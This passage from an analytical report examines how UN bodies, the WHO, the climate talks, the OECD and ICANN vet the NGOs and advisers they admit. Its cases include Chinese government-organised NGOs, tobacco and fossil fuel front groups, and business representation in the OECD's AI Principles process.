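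That third criterion is the weakest. An NGO can sincerely agree with its government, and a British charity would not become a government body by praising Britain's record on disability. Praise is even less informative where criticism is dangerous. In 2013 Chinese authorities detained the activist Cao Shunli as she tried to fly to a training course in Geneva. She had pressed the government to let citizens contribute to its report to the Council. She died in March 2014, reportedly after officials denied her adequate medical care. An organisation in that environment may praise the government out of conviction, out of fear or on instruction, and its words could be identical in all three cases. Saward raised the same difficulty about apparent acceptance in closed societies.

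Having an official among an NGO's leaders is better evidence, though this criterion covers very different cases. The secretary-general of one prominent NGO is also the human rights director at the party's propaganda department, which leaves the NGO little independence. An NGO vice-president with a minor job in local government might have no influence. The funding criterion comes closest to the usual meaning of a GONGO, but it could also include a European aid charity that depends on grants from its own government and makes its own decisions.

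ICIJ found that 12 organisations let the Chinese Communist Party intervene in their decisions, which can include approving large donations or leadership appointments. This is the most telling evidence of control, but it is not one of the three criteria. The criteria also exclude government or party supervision, and rightly so. All Chinese NGOs must register with a ministry and accept such supervision, so no mainland NGO could pass if supervision alone counted.

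Without the criterion on statements, at least 46 of the 106 groups would still be classed as GONGOs, so the general finding still holds. These groups may not have broken ECOSOC's rules, which allow government money if the NGO declares it. The application form includes questions about state funding and about officials in an NGO's leadership, so the Committee may have known about some of these government ties and approved the groups anyway.

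Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, did not directly answer ICIJ's questions about the NGOs but said China had contributed "constructively to global human rights governance". The China Society for Human Rights Studies, whose leaders include three people with party posts, told ICIJ, "We are simply an academic institution."

### Crowding the speakers' list

The speakers' lists for the Council's sessions included three Chinese NGOs in 2018 and 33 in 2024, when they appeared about 300 times. ICIJ's account of its methods gives the increase as "more than twentyfold" rather than elevenfold, perhaps because it counts appearances. None of the NGOs' statements criticised China.

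Over the same period the number of Chinese NGOs with consultative status almost doubled, so new admissions explain only part of the rise. Roughly 55 must have had status in 2018, and nearly all were silent at the Council. The Society for Human Rights Studies, the most active speaker, gained status in 1998. A stricter Committee would not have affected groups already admitted.

China's foreign ministry said in 2020 that it had "vigorously supported and guided" domestic NGOs to become active at the UN, and since 2021 provincial and municipal governments have run seminars and online tutorials on applying for consultative status. This help explains how so many groups learned to use the system at once, but it doesn't prove that officials write their speeches.

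NGOs have no vote in the Council, but they can influence what its members hear because speaking time is limited. After reviewing China's human rights record in January 2024, the Council held a later session on the outcome, with ten speaking slots for NGOs. Five went to Chinese groups that ICIJ classed as government-organized NGOs. A woman speaking for the Beijing Crafts Council and the China Ethnic Minority Association praised the government's support for ethnic arts. AFP's *China deploys army of fake NGOs at UN to intimidate critics* (2025) reports that more than half of the groups at the review, which AFP attended, were pro-government. Both counts could be correct if AFP included groups from other countries that support China's government.

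Five slots for supporters left at most five for everyone else, including Tibetan, Uyghur and Hong Kong campaigners. Even NGOs on the list may not get to speak. UN Watch's *Pakistan Tries to Stifle NGO Voices* describes a session on Canada's review that ran late and ended before all ten listed NGOs had spoken, because the interpreters could not stay. The Council's president put the undelivered speeches on the record, and Pakistan objected to the precedent.

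A government that can call on dozens of accredited groups can capture the agenda without a vote. It can fill a large share of any short speakers' list without breaking a rule, making civil society appear divided about its record. Its critics have far fewer speakers to call on. Carmen Lau of the Hong Kong Democracy Council told ICIJ that organisations like hers could never apply for status and always work through other NGOs.

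Fear also keeps some activists away. Fifteen activists and lawyers told ICIJ that suspected proxies for the Chinese government had watched or harassed them. In March 2024 a group of activists met the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, in ISHR's offices because several of them no longer dared to enter the UN complex. Four uninvited people arrived, saying they came from a "Guangdong Human Rights Association". ISHR identified one of them as Zhou Lulu, who had spoken at the Council days earlier on behalf of the Society for Human Rights Studies. When asked about the visit, Zhou said she could not remember.

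There is good evidence that these groups can take over an NGO debate, but much weaker evidence that this changes how states vote. In 2022 nearly 1,000 organisations, including 20 accredited Chinese NGOs, signed an open letter asking Türk's predecessor, Michelle Bachelet, not to publish her report on Xinjiang, but she published it. A proposal to debate Xinjiang then failed by two votes, and ICIJ attributed much of the pressure to telephone calls from President Xi Jinping to other heads of state. The figure of five slots out of ten also comes from a single session about China itself, where the government had the strongest reason to crowd the list.

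The UN human rights office told ICIJ that it could not separate "authentic" from "non-authentic" NGOs because the distinction was unworkable and open to abuse. Some members of the Committee on NGOs delay critics, which supports the worry about abuse. The office reviewed ISHR's evidence about the four visitors and raised the matter with the Chinese government, but it left the incident out of the UN's annual report on reprisals, saying the information did not fully meet the threshold.

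### What a periodic check would have caught

The UN could probably have exposed the hijacking of the canners' committee by writing to its last known officers or asking for a current extract from the register where it was incorporated. The peace commission's hijacking should have been even easier to detect, because the commission had been inactive for a quarter of a century. But the UN's 2007 lists place the commission on the Roster, so it did not have to file the four-yearly reports. Requiring these reports from NGOs on the Roster would help only if someone outside the NGO confirmed their contents, since people willing to use a dead man's name would also be willing to write a false report.

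Discovering that one family was behind ten NGOs was more difficult. UN staff could search their own files for repeated email addresses and telephone numbers, which might work if the network was as careless with those as it was with domains. Shared delegates are weaker evidence. One name on the September 2007 list appears under both the peace commission and another peace institute, but David Littman's name also appears under two unrelated organisations, apparently as a matter of routine. The cash payments became known only through journalists' reporting. A similar network would be harder to trace today because, as Machado and colleagues warn, owners now register domains anonymously.

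Checking letters and register extracts would have revealed nothing wrong with most of the Chinese groups, which exist and appoint their own speakers. A yearly form asking about officers' other posts and the share of state funding would be more useful. It would also pick up changes after admission, such as the state funding ICIJ counted, which included only money that groups received after gaining status. The reporters needed months because they were investigating more than 100 organisations from outside. They searched in Chinese, recovered deleted pages from web archives and found that some groups' Chinese websites differed from their English ones. Staff who read Chinese could check a sample of declarations much more quickly.

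The UN could print the answers beside each speaker's name, along with the speaker's own organisation if the slot was borrowed. Delegates could then judge authenticity for themselves, without an official having to rule on it. But exiled critics rely on borrowed slots, and some would be in danger if the UN published their affiliations, so they would need a way to withhold them. Disclosure would also leave the five slots occupied. Limiting the slots for groups from any one country would free some of them, but it would also silence honest groups from that country, and a determined government could get round the limit by using friendly organisations registered elsewhere.

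## Asking who pays: the WHO and the UN climate talks

ECOSOC asks applicants for their accounts and donors, but it doesn't verify the answers. Two other parts of the UN system have gone further in asking about money. WHO staff investigate who controls an organisation before working with it. The published list of participants in the UN climate talks gives their employers and, for some, their funders.

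### How companies took over a growers' association

The WHO learned about front groups from the tobacco industry's conduct. A committee of experts searched the companies' internal files for the WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000). The experts accused the companies of placing their own consultants in WHO positions and lobbying delegates from developing countries to resist anti-tobacco resolutions, according to CBS News' *WHO Slams Big Tobacco's Global Tactics*. Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence* describes how the companies also attacked the WHO through supposedly independent people and organisations.

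One of these organisations was the International Tobacco Growers' Association, the front group in Durkee's account. Its members were real growers' organisations, which founded it in 1984. The manufacturers had their own international body, INFOTAB, which grew out of a committee that seven chief executives set up in 1977. By 1984 INFOTAB had 69 members in 57 countries, but everyone knew it spoke for cigarette makers. In 1988 its staff proposed paying for the growers' association, expecting that manufacturers, as the main funders, could keep it to political work. Consultants working for the companies then helped to run it, while farmers' leaders spoke for it.

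The association existed, its officers had authority to speak for it, and its members grew tobacco, so only asking about its backing would have exposed the arrangement. The backing mattered because farmers and manufacturers disagree about some things, most obviously the price of leaf. A growers' body that depended on manufacturers was unlikely to raise that subject with delegates.

Philip Morris and British American Tobacco denied the accusations and said the WHO had misrepresented their past activities, according to NNBW's *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs*. But company documents show similar methods during the negotiations for the WHO's tobacco treaty, which governments adopted in 2003. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* (Weishaar, Collin and colleagues, 2012) found that companies portrayed tobacco control as an agenda of rich countries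 and used consultations with interested parties to delay decisions.

### How the WHO decides what an organisation is

In May 2016 the member states of the WHO adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, the first set of rules in the UN system to cover every kind of dealing with outside organisations. It divides these organisations into four categories: NGOs, private sector entities, philanthropic foundations and academic institutions. The WHO staff manual classes business associations as private sector entities, whereas ECOSOC accredits them as NGOs.

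An organisation has to tell the WHO about its legal status, aims, membership, governing bodies, assets, annual income, sources of funding and main affiliations. A specialised unit then checks the answers against media reports, company directories and public records. For low-risk contacts, staff can use a shorter procedure.

The unit must also decide whether an organisation that calls itself an NGO is "at arm's length" from business. The framework defines this as being independent of a company, taking no instructions from it, and being clearly free of its influence, both in fact and to a reasonable observer. Staff look at funding, seats on decision-making bodies and any other channel of influence. If they find that companies have enough influence, they treat the organisation as a private sector entity, regardless of its constitution. An organisation that takes business money but makes its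 own decisions can remain an NGO, though the WHO may still refuse its money for work on norms and standards.

The WHO publishes an online register with the main information about each organisation and a short description of its dealings with the WHO. Rival groups and journalists can check the register for omissions. It is less useful for learning whether the people an organisation claims to represent agree with that organisation, because organisations provide information about their members and finances under the framework.

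Under these rules, the invented Global Alliance of Small AI Developers would be a private sector entity because its twelve members are businesses. One company pays 80% of its budget, which would be a warning sign, but staff might not need to investigate it. The alliance could still seek "official relations", the status that lets NGOs, foundations and international business associations speak but not vote at meetings of the WHO's governing bodies. Individual companies cannot have that status.

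The framework also bans private companies from lending staff to the WHO, which addresses the problem of planted consultants. IP-Watch (2016), a Geneva news service, reported that NGOs, foundations and academic institutions may still lend staff if the WHO justifies each case in an annual report. A company could therefore place someone through a foundation if the WHO's staff wrongly judged it to be independent.

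Opinions differed on how much the framework left to such judgements. G2H2, a network of health groups in Geneva, published an article objecting that the text sets no firm rule on conflicts of interest outside the tobacco and arms industries. With companies that harm health in other ways, the WHO need only exercise "particular caution", a phrase that both a soft drinks manufacturer and its critics could cite in their favour.

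### The ban on tobacco, and what it does to growers

The WHO doesn't deal with the tobacco or arms industries at all. The handbook quoted in WHO's *Framework on engagement with non-State actors* (2018) sets a much stricter test for tobacco than the arm's-length test. It excludes manufacturers and sellers, anyone who lobbies, advertises or gives legal advice for them, and any organisation that has them among its members. It also excludes organisations that tobacco companies fund, even if they make their own decisions.

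Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty gives governments a related duty to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines to the article describe the industry's conflict with public health as irreconcilable and advise governments to meet the industry only when necessary, and in the open. Governments should also leave tobacco lobbyists out of their delegations to WHO negotiations, as Transparency International EU's *112 organisations call on EU Climate Commissioner to ban fossil fuel lobbyists* points out.

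Growers are the hardest case for these rules. The treaty affects them directly because it aims to reduce demand for their crop, and under it governments are meant to promote other ways for them to earn a living. They have a strong claim to be heard under Montanaro's principle that people should have some say in decisions that affect them. Yet the handbook's wording could exclude even a growers' union that had never taken company money, because farmers sell tobacco. The association's history justifies excluding it, but is a much weaker reason for excluding growers in general, who would then depend on their governments to speak for them. A forum could give growers more of a say by inviting farmers' unions that can show they take no money from manufacturers.

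### Who can hand out a badge at the climate talks

The yearly conferences (COPs) under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) have no comparable exclusion. To attend as an observer, an organisation must show that it is competent in the convention's subject, has its own legal personality and is non-profit or tax-exempt. The convention's secretariat reviews the documents, and governments can admit the organisation unless a third of those present object. Before COP30, held in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, the secretariat could not confirm that 17 Brazilian applicants fully met the requirements, but still listed them for governments to consider (UNFCCC, 2025).

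Most admitted NGOs join one of nine constituencies, such as business, environment, research, trade unions or youth, which share out speaking time. An NGO's constituency describes the organisation but not necessarily its delegates, because admitted organisations can nominate whomever they like (Xie, Escher and colleagues, *Tracing inclusivity at UNFCCC conferences through side events and interest group dynamics*, 2025). Grist reported that activists at COP28 in Dubai accused fossil fuel companies of disguising how many staff they sent by spreading them across several trade groups.

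Governments can also issue badges, including "Party overflow" badges for guests outside their official teams. The table shows COP30 attendance from UNFCCC's *List of participants* (2025), along with the funding question the secretariat introduced that year.

| Badge | Who hands it out | People at COP30 | Funding question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Governments, for official delegations | 7,527 | No |
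| Party overflow | Governments, for guests | 8,979 | No |
| NGO | Admitted organisations | 9,433 | Yes, but people may refuse |
| Host country guest | The host government | 1,324 | No |

### What participants have to disclose

In 2023 the secretariat began requiring all registrants to give an affiliation. It also asked about their relationship with whoever had nominated them. People could decline to answer that question, but the Associated Press reported that the list would show who had declined.

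UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process* describes three more fields that the secretariat added for observers from COP30 onwards. Observers must choose a type of home organisation from a menu. They may also name who is paying for them to attend and declare that their participation is in line with the aims of the climate agreements. If they don't answer, the published list shows that they declined.

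Publishing refusals puts some pressure on people to answer without forcing them to. But an activist protecting a donor from a hostile government looks the same on the list as a lobbyist protecting a client. The funding field also covers only the "immediate" source. If a company gives money to an association and the association buys the plane ticket, a participant can truthfully name just the association.

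The largest gap is on the government side. The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International welcomed the new fields but criticised them for being voluntary and aimed mainly at observers, when state delegates often conceal their affiliations. Its *Transparency concerns at COP30* found that 54% of people in national delegations either left out their type of affiliation or chose a vague one such as "Guest". Russia, Tanzania, South Africa and Mexico gave no affiliation for anyone on a Party badge. The 2023 rule was compulsory, but governments that ignored it evidently still got their badges.

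### Counting fossil fuel delegates

The best-known use of the participants' list is the yearly count of fossil fuel lobbyists by Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO), a coalition of more than 450 campaign groups. *KBPO's fossil fuel lobbyist research* (2025) explains the method. Researchers go through the list line by line, helped by a script that flags people from earlier counts, and fact-checkers review the results. A person counts as a fossil fuel lobbyist if either their declared affiliation or the delegation that nominated them can "reasonably be assumed" to aim at influencing policy in the industry's interest. In practice this covers companies with significant business in fossil fuels, associations in which such companies have a leading role, and everybody on those associations' delegations.

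The number of fossil fuel lobbyists rose from 636 at COP27 in 2022 to more than 2,450 at COP28, then fell to 1,773 at COP29, according to Global Witness' *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29*. At COP30 it was 1,602. Total attendance fell faster, so their share of participants rose from 3% at COP28 to 3.8% at COP30, as AFP's *Fossil fuel lobbyists out in force at Amazon climate talks* (2025) reported.

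Some entries in the 2025 count are unexpected. AFP found that it included Ørsted, a Danish wind energy company that still trades gas, and EDF, a French electricity company that generates mostly nuclear power. It also included a sustainability foundation in Venice because the oil company Eni is a member. Patrick Galey of Global Witness told AFP that renewable companies belonging to fossil fuel groups were "at the beck and call" of their owners. That argument is reasonable for subsidiaries but doesn't apply to the foundation.

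Counting whole delegations raises a similar problem. *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (Kick Big Polluters Out, 2025) reports that the International Emissions Trading Association brought 60 people to COP30, including staff of ExxonMobil, BP and TotalEnergies. But Xie and colleagues found that staff of the major oil and gas companies made up less than 10% of the association's delegation at COP28. The coalition answers that people who accept a badge from such an association have chosen to align themselves with it. This assumes that they knew how the coalition would classify the association, or would have cared if they had known.

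Other features of the method make the count too low. It misses anyone who concealed their affiliation, and it leaves out banks, consultancies and law firms with clients in many sectors, even if they came to lobby for an oil company. The total is therefore a fair count of participants with declared ties to the industry, but a poor measure of how many people lobbied for it. Kick Big Polluters Out acknowledges that it cannot track what each person does at the conference. When an activist confronted Patrick Pouyanné, TotalEnergies' chief executive, in Belém, he denied being a lobbyist, but governments do not have to accept a chief executive's own description of his visit.

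The coalition changed its approach for COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Kick Big Polluters Out (2026) reported 103 companies and associations whose lobbying obstructed climate policy or was badly out of line with it, based on scores from the think tank InfluenceMap. Sixty were fossil fuel groups, and the rest included banks, food companies and three technology groups. The counts by badge route add up to 501 people: 222 on Party overflow badges, 203 with NGOs, 45 guests of the host country and 31 on official delegations.

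The new method has the advantage of selecting companies by their lobbying record instead of their line of business. But the count now depends on InfluenceMap's scores and cannot be compared with the previous year's 1,602, so the lower number does not show that the industry stayed away. The provisional lists for Antalya had 92,934 people on them, including more than 14,000 guests of the host country, compared with about 1,000 such guests in Belém, according to Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026).

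### Whether disclosure changed who came

The count jumped at COP28, when disclosing affiliation became compulsory. Global Witness thinks many of the people this revealed had probably attended earlier conferences unnoticed. Some of the rise must have other causes, because COP28 was also the largest conference up to that time and its president ran the Emirati state oil company. The rule gave outsiders far more information about who attended, but it evidently did not keep the industry out.

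The funding question doesn't seem to have driven lobbyists from NGO badges to government ones. Nearly 70% of the lobbyists counted at COP29 had Party or Party overflow badges, according to Transparency International's *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust*. The next year, when only observers faced the question, the share was at most 48%, based on Kick Big Polluters Out's count of 599 lobbyists on overflow badges and 164 on government badges. This is only weak evidence because the two conferences had different hosts and guests, but people also have little reason to change badges to avoid a question they can decline to answer.

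Publicity has had some effect on governments, though this seems to depend on whether they mind being named. The European Commission has brought no fossil fuel representatives to the talks for three years in a row, but it won't promise to continue. Before COP31, campaigners wrote to France, Belgium and Italy asking them to do the same. Sabido (2026) reported in *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* that France's number fell from 22 to 17 and that Belgium left out two gas companies, but that Italy's number rose from 12 to 50. Despite the report's title, France and Italy together brought almost twice as many as the year before.

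Even then, these people may find another sponsor. Transparency International's *COP Talks* found that 63 representatives with fossil fuel links entered COP30 through nine EU member states, although the Commission had screened its own delegation. Most came from utilities, finance and infrastructure firms rather than oil and gas companies.

Organisers can also stop disclosing who delegates work for. In October 2026 the UN's biodiversity convention removed company affiliations from the list of some 9,300 delegates to its conference in Armenia. Sherrington, Carlile and Wear (2026), in *UN Fails to Disclose Company Names on Biodiversity Summit Delegates List*, still identified people from Shell, Bayer and other companies by matching names with earlier lists. That method can't find anyone attending for the first time. The official number of business delegates fell 60% from the previous conference,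 while total attendance fell 30%, but without affiliations it is hard to tell how much of the difference is real.

### Whether the tobacco rule would suit other industries

The 112 organisations that wrote to the EU's climate commissioner wanted governments to treat oil and gas companies as they treat tobacco companies. They argued that asking ExxonMobil how to leave fossil fuels behind makes no more sense than asking Philip Morris how to stop people smoking. The comparison holds to the extent that the companies' profits depend on slowing the policy. It is weaker on expertise, because a government can tax cigarettes without a manufacturer's help, whereas cutting emissions involves grids, pipelines and power stations that energy companies run. Xie and colleagues note that governments have listed carbon capture and hydrogen among the essential technologies, and that oil companies favour both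 partly because their existing skills carry over. The companies therefore have useful knowledge of these technologies, but also a reason to exaggerate what the technologies can do.

Excluding companies as observers would also miss state-owned companies. Xie and colleagues found that national oil companies came to COP28 mostly through their own governments, while international oil companies relied more on business NGOs. A rule like Article 5.3, which binds governments, would cover both kinds of company, but only if governments wanted to keep out companies whose income they depend on.

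AI resembles the tobacco case less than climate does. The companies that a treaty would regulate build the most capable systems and know things about their training and failures that outsiders cannot easily learn. Delegates who refused to meet them would lose that evidence and would still hear the companies' arguments from governments that agreed with them. The companies' interests also vary, and a single company may sincerely want a safety rule for everyone while lobbying to make it lighter.

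The WHO's treatment of ordinary businesses is therefore a better model for AI than its ban on the tobacco industry. Under such rules, AI companies and the groups they control would speak as businesses. They could give evidence, but could not lend staff to the secretariat or pay for standards to be written. The arm's-length test would be hard to apply. For example, an institute might get most of its budget from one AI company and still publish good research on the risks of that company's models. WHO staff would have to ask who chooses its projects, who can stop a report, and whether it could survive if the company withdrew its money. They could not learn this from a registration form that asked only for the immediate source of funding.

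## The OECD: leaving the check to umbrella bodies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brings together 38 mostly wealthy countries that agree standards on subjects from tax to AI. For each sector it wants to hear from, it recognises an umbrella body, an association of associations, and lets that body decide who belongs, whereas ECOSOC examines hundreds of applicants a year itself. The OECD recognises four such bodies for digital policy, one each for business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community.

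### Who belongs and who pays

The business body began in 1962 as the Business and Industry Advisory Committee (BIAC) and now calls itself Business at OECD. According to the OECD, its founders gave it the "sole objective" of acting as the go-between for the OECD and the business world. Its core members are more than 45 national business federations. They send their own staff, company employees and people from national trade associations to its policy groups, which agree positions by consensus.

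The heads of the federations admit new members and approve the budget, according to Business at OECD's *Executive Board*. Multinationals can become "Friends", which give money and lend staff. Business at OECD's *Our Friends* limits this status to companies that belong to their home country's federation, but doesn't state how much they give. The borrowed staff work for the business body, not the OECD, so this is not the practice the WHO banned. Still, a company that can spare an employee probably has more influence on a joint paper than one that can't.

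The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) is older than the OECD. It dates from 1948 (TUAC 2008), when the United States launched the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe. TUAC reports that its members are 59 national union centres from 32 OECD countries, so six OECD countries have none. According to TUAC's older website, the members' leaders meet twice a year in a Plenary that sets membership fees, elects officers and approves major policy statements.

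Civil society waited much longer for an advisory body. Campaigners asked for one in 1998, and the OECD's internet policy committee accepted one in December 2008, together with the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC), according to the EFF, an American digital rights group. The Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) covers only digital policy. Under its *Reference Documents* (2016), organisations and individuals can join if they endorse its founding declaration, show a commitment to the public interest, and don't represent a business, a technical organisation or a government. CSISAC names foundations among its donors, including the Open Society Institute and Ford, but again doesn't give amounts. An elected steering committee of six to eight members consults the other members and has the final say on controversial issues.

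CSISAC has publicly disagreed with the OECD. In 2011, according to its member APC, it refused to endorse a communiqué on internet policy, saying the text could undermine free expression and privacy. In 2022 members of its steering committee objected to the closed process behind an OECD declaration on government access to personal data, and at least five of them signed the CSISAC statement by name. World Privacy Forum's *Statement regarding OECD Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data* adds that the Forum's director raised the complaint with the ministers in person.

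Disagreement inside an umbrella body is much harder to see, because consensus leaves no vote count and there seem to be no public figures on how often a federation in BIAC or a union centre in TUAC has objected to a joint position. An outsider reading a BIAC paper can't tell whether every member wanted it or a few wrote it and the rest did not object.

### How the AI Principles went through these channels

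The OECD AI Principles of 2019 were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In May 2018 the digital policy committee decided to set up an expert group to prepare them. The OECD (2024) describes the process as participatory, with over 50 experts from government, industry, unions and elsewhere. Readers can count the members using the OECD's list.

| Route into the group | Members |
|---|---|
| Governments and the European Commission | 33 |
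| Individual invitation | 13 |
| Business at OECD | 4 |
| TUAC | 2 |
| CSISAC | 2 |
| ITAC | 1 |

Of the four business delegates, one worked for IBM and one for Microsoft. The other two are listed only under BIAC. USCIB, an American business association that works through BIAC, reported that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the text, so the other two very probably worked for Facebook and Google. If so, BIAC, which claims to represent more than 10 million companies, sent delegates from four American technology companies and none from a small firm or an industry that mainly buys AI.

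An innocent explanation is that these companies knew the subject best, and expert advice needs no mandate. But the label "BIAC" implies a mandate from business as a whole, and in two cases it appears in place of the person's employer, which would have let readers question that mandate. The list does name the employers of Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Verity Harding of DeepMind, who were invited as individuals, so readers learned less about the people an umbrella body had vouched for.

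The group worked out a common understanding of what an AI system is and the stages of its life cycle. According to the OECD, this informed the draft that the OECD Council, made up only of governments and the European Commission, adopted on 22 May 2019. The group's membership list does not show who proposed which wording.

BIAC remained involved with the Principles afterwards. In July 2022 it published a paper on how companies were applying them, which its Digital Policy Committee lists among its AI work. Ministers updated the Principles on 3 May 2024, mainly to take account of general-purpose and generative AI. BIAC sent eight people to that ministerial meeting and identified only one of them by a policy group, its digital policy co-chair Chris Sharrock, who works for Microsoft. There appears to be no public list of who commented on the update, so the roles of unions and civil society are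 harder to trace.

### How experts get in now

Fourteen countries and the EU founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020 to support responsible AI. GPAI merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024. The partnership now includes 46 countries and the EU, with more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

The merger plan (GPAI, 2024) allowed member governments to nominate experts and the OECD secretariat to invite others for balance. It set no time limit on the experts' participation. Business, unions, civil society and the technical community may speak in the Plenary, where governments approve publications by consensus, but they take no part in the decision. They also have seats on a steering group that prepares proposals.

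In the same month, the OECD (2024) issued more detailed terms of reference for its AI expert groups. Governments may nominate up to two members per group, as may each of the four umbrella bodies. Anyone they add after that joins as an observer, which makes little practical difference. The secretariat passes each nominee's qualifications to the group's co-chairs, who decide whether to send an invitation. The secretariat chooses the co-chairs after consulting governments and experts. Unlike the merger plan, these terms limit participation to a year at a time, and renewal depends partly on attendance.

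This procedure checks whether nominees know the subject but not who pays them, though they must report a change of job. Experts must avoid conflicts of interest and report any that arise to the secretariat and co-chairs, who handle them case by case. An expert with a conflict has the "option" to withdraw from a discussion or send a replacement. The OECD may publish an expert's photo and short biography. The OECD profile *Suso Baleato* lists the CSISAC secretary's position, his working groups and his stakeholder type, "civil society". This is a fair answer to the question of authority but doesn't cover backing.

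The rules also make it difficult for an expert to represent anyone. Participants must exercise their judgement regardless of the interests of the body that nominated them, and may not pass on a group's materials without authorisation. A union nominee who wanted nurses' views on a draft about hospital software would need permission to show it to them. Without it, the nurses could not do what Saward calls reading back. Confidentiality lets officials speak freely and try out ideas, so there is a case for it in a group that only gives advice. But it is then misleading to count the nominee's presence as proof that the group has heard from workers.

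### What delegation saves and what it hides

The OECD's digital policy committee saves considerable work by dealing with only four bodies. A national federation that has worked with a company for years is far better placed than an official in Paris to know whether the company is real and who speaks for it, and the federation does the work of checking.

Delegation also makes it harder for governments to choose which critics take part. No OECD government has a vote on who joins CSISAC, so none can delay a critic's entry as members of ECOSOC's committee do. CSISAC also kept its place after the 2011 refusal. Governments do decide which sectors get an umbrella body, however, and the OECD has been slow to include civil society. Business and unions have a channel into nearly all its work, while civil society has an equivalent only in digital policy, though CSISAC's charter says that the OECD endorsed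 a wider role for it in 2016.

The main drawback is that each sector gives the forum a single view. Business at OECD's *2026 Policy Group Profiles* (2026) names the people who lead its digital committee, with their employers. Nine of the eleven work for companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Intel, Deutsche Telekom and Walmart, and the other two work for national federations. A separate committee for small firms has its own priority on AI. The list of leaders doesn't show who does the drafting. For everyone else who takes part, Business at OECD's *About Us* gives only a total of more than 3,000 people.

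Large members have different interests. Microsoft sells AI systems and Walmart mostly uses them, so they could easily disagree about which of them should pay when a system causes harm. A consensus paper tends to leave such subjects out, and delegates who read it may conclude that business has no view on them.

CSISAC publishes its election results, which neither of the older bodies seems to do, and the results show how few people take part. CSISAC (2015) reported that 69 of 115 ballots came back, though the percentages it published imply only 51 voters, perhaps because some ballots were blank. In 2017, 66 of 135 came back. CSISAC (2019) held no vote because there were five candidates for the five elected places. The same few people also recur. Marc Rotenberg, for example, then head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), joined the steering committee in 2015, 2017 and 2019 and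 was one of CSISAC's two experts on the AI group. EPIC's Public Voice Project was also among CSISAC's donors.

None of this was secret, and the volunteers who keep attending meetings about data standards are probably doing useful work for others. But a body that calls itself the voice of civil society at the OECD, and elects its leaders with about 66 ballots, comes close to being a thin association. It may have become thinner since, as the news archive of CSISAC (2021) announces no steering committee after the one for 2022 and 2023. That may only mean that nobody updates the page. But because dormant NGOs have been hijacked in Geneva, the gap is a good reason for the OECD to ask each umbrella body every year for its current officers, its members and the number who voted.

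The invented Global Alliance of Small AI Developers could easily enter the OECD's system. CSISAC would have to turn it away because it represents businesses, but it could join a national federation, or apply to BIAC as an international sector association, and then contribute to a joint paper. BIAC's members might well ask about the alliance's main funder. Nothing would prompt the OECD to ask, and readers of the paper wouldn't know that the alliance existed.

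### What the OECD tells governments to do

Ministers adopted the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2024) on the same day they updated the AI Principles. It replaced a 2010 version, which the OECD says Austria, Chile, France, Ireland and the EU used in writing their own rules. Like the Principles, the revised version is not legally binding.

The Recommendation covers front organisations, though it never uses the term. Its definition of lobbying includes influence through someone else, and it counts anyone acting "under the direction or control" of another party as a lobbyist. Under the Recommendation, governments should publish who is lobbying and on whose behalf. Lobbyists should disclose their sources of funding above a reasonable threshold, what they give other organisations to lobby, and any campaigning they do through trade associations,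 think tanks or grassroots movements. An independent authority should check the declarations and be able to impose sanctions.

The most useful part of this rule is that both the payer and the recipient must report. If a front group leaves its sponsor off a form, it can still be caught if the sponsor's own form lists the payment. Cigarette makers would have had to declare their funding of the growers' association even if the farmers' leaders had said nothing. The method fails if both sides lie or if the money passes through a country without the rule. It also depends on the authority having enough staff to compare the forms.

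The Recommendation also says governments should publish the funding of their advisory groups and the members' private interests and current and past professional affiliations. The OECD's own terms for AI experts provide only for a photo and a short biography. If the OECD had followed the Recommendation's advice in 2019, its list could not have given "BIAC" as the employer of two lobbyists.

In the OECD's defence, the Recommendation is addressed to governments, which can pass laws, whereas OECD expert groups issue no official decisions. The experts are also unpaid volunteers who give a few hours a month, and a long form might put off the academics more than the lobbyists. But the groups' advisory role is a weak excuse, because the Recommendation also applies to national groups that only give advice. It covers delegations to international forums too, an addition that Transparency International's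 *Statement on the revised Recommendation of the OECD council* welcomed. A government that follows it should therefore publish the interests of the experts it sends to Paris. Experts who come through an umbrella body or a secretariat invitation belong to no government's delegation, so only the OECD is in a position to ask about their interests.

The OECD secretariat could use the expert groups' annual review of participants to collect their employers, nominating bodies and main sources of income for the online profiles, which would take little extra work. Asking BIAC to publish what each of its Friends pays would meet more resistance, because it would show how much business representation depends on a few companies.

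## ICANN's user groups: who speaks for internet users

The OECD lets one elected council speak for civil society, and few people vote for its leaders. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has tried to give a voice to a much larger group, all internet users. ICANN is a California nonprofit that coordinates domain names, such as those ending in .org, and the numerical addresses behind them. It began work in 1998, when the US government started to hand over functions it had controlled. Governments, internet service providers, trademark lawyers and companies that sell domain names have their own channels into ICANN. Users are harder to include because nobody keeps a register of them and most have never heard of ICANN.

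ICANN has tried two ways of representing internet users. In 2000 it let individual users elect directors online. It later dropped those elections and built a network of local associations, whose representatives advise the board.

### The election of 2000

The original plan reserved nine of 18 board seats for directors representing individual users, whom ICANN called "at-large" members. The board first favoured an indirect election, but after NGOs objected, it decided in March 2000 that members would directly elect five directors, one for each region of the world. Anyone with an email address and a postal address could join for free.

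To verify applicants, ICANN (2000) sent each one a member number and password by email and a PIN by post. Applicants had to enter all three on its website to activate their membership. Mailing the PIN made it harder to register fake voters in bulk, because someone had to collect the mail at each address.

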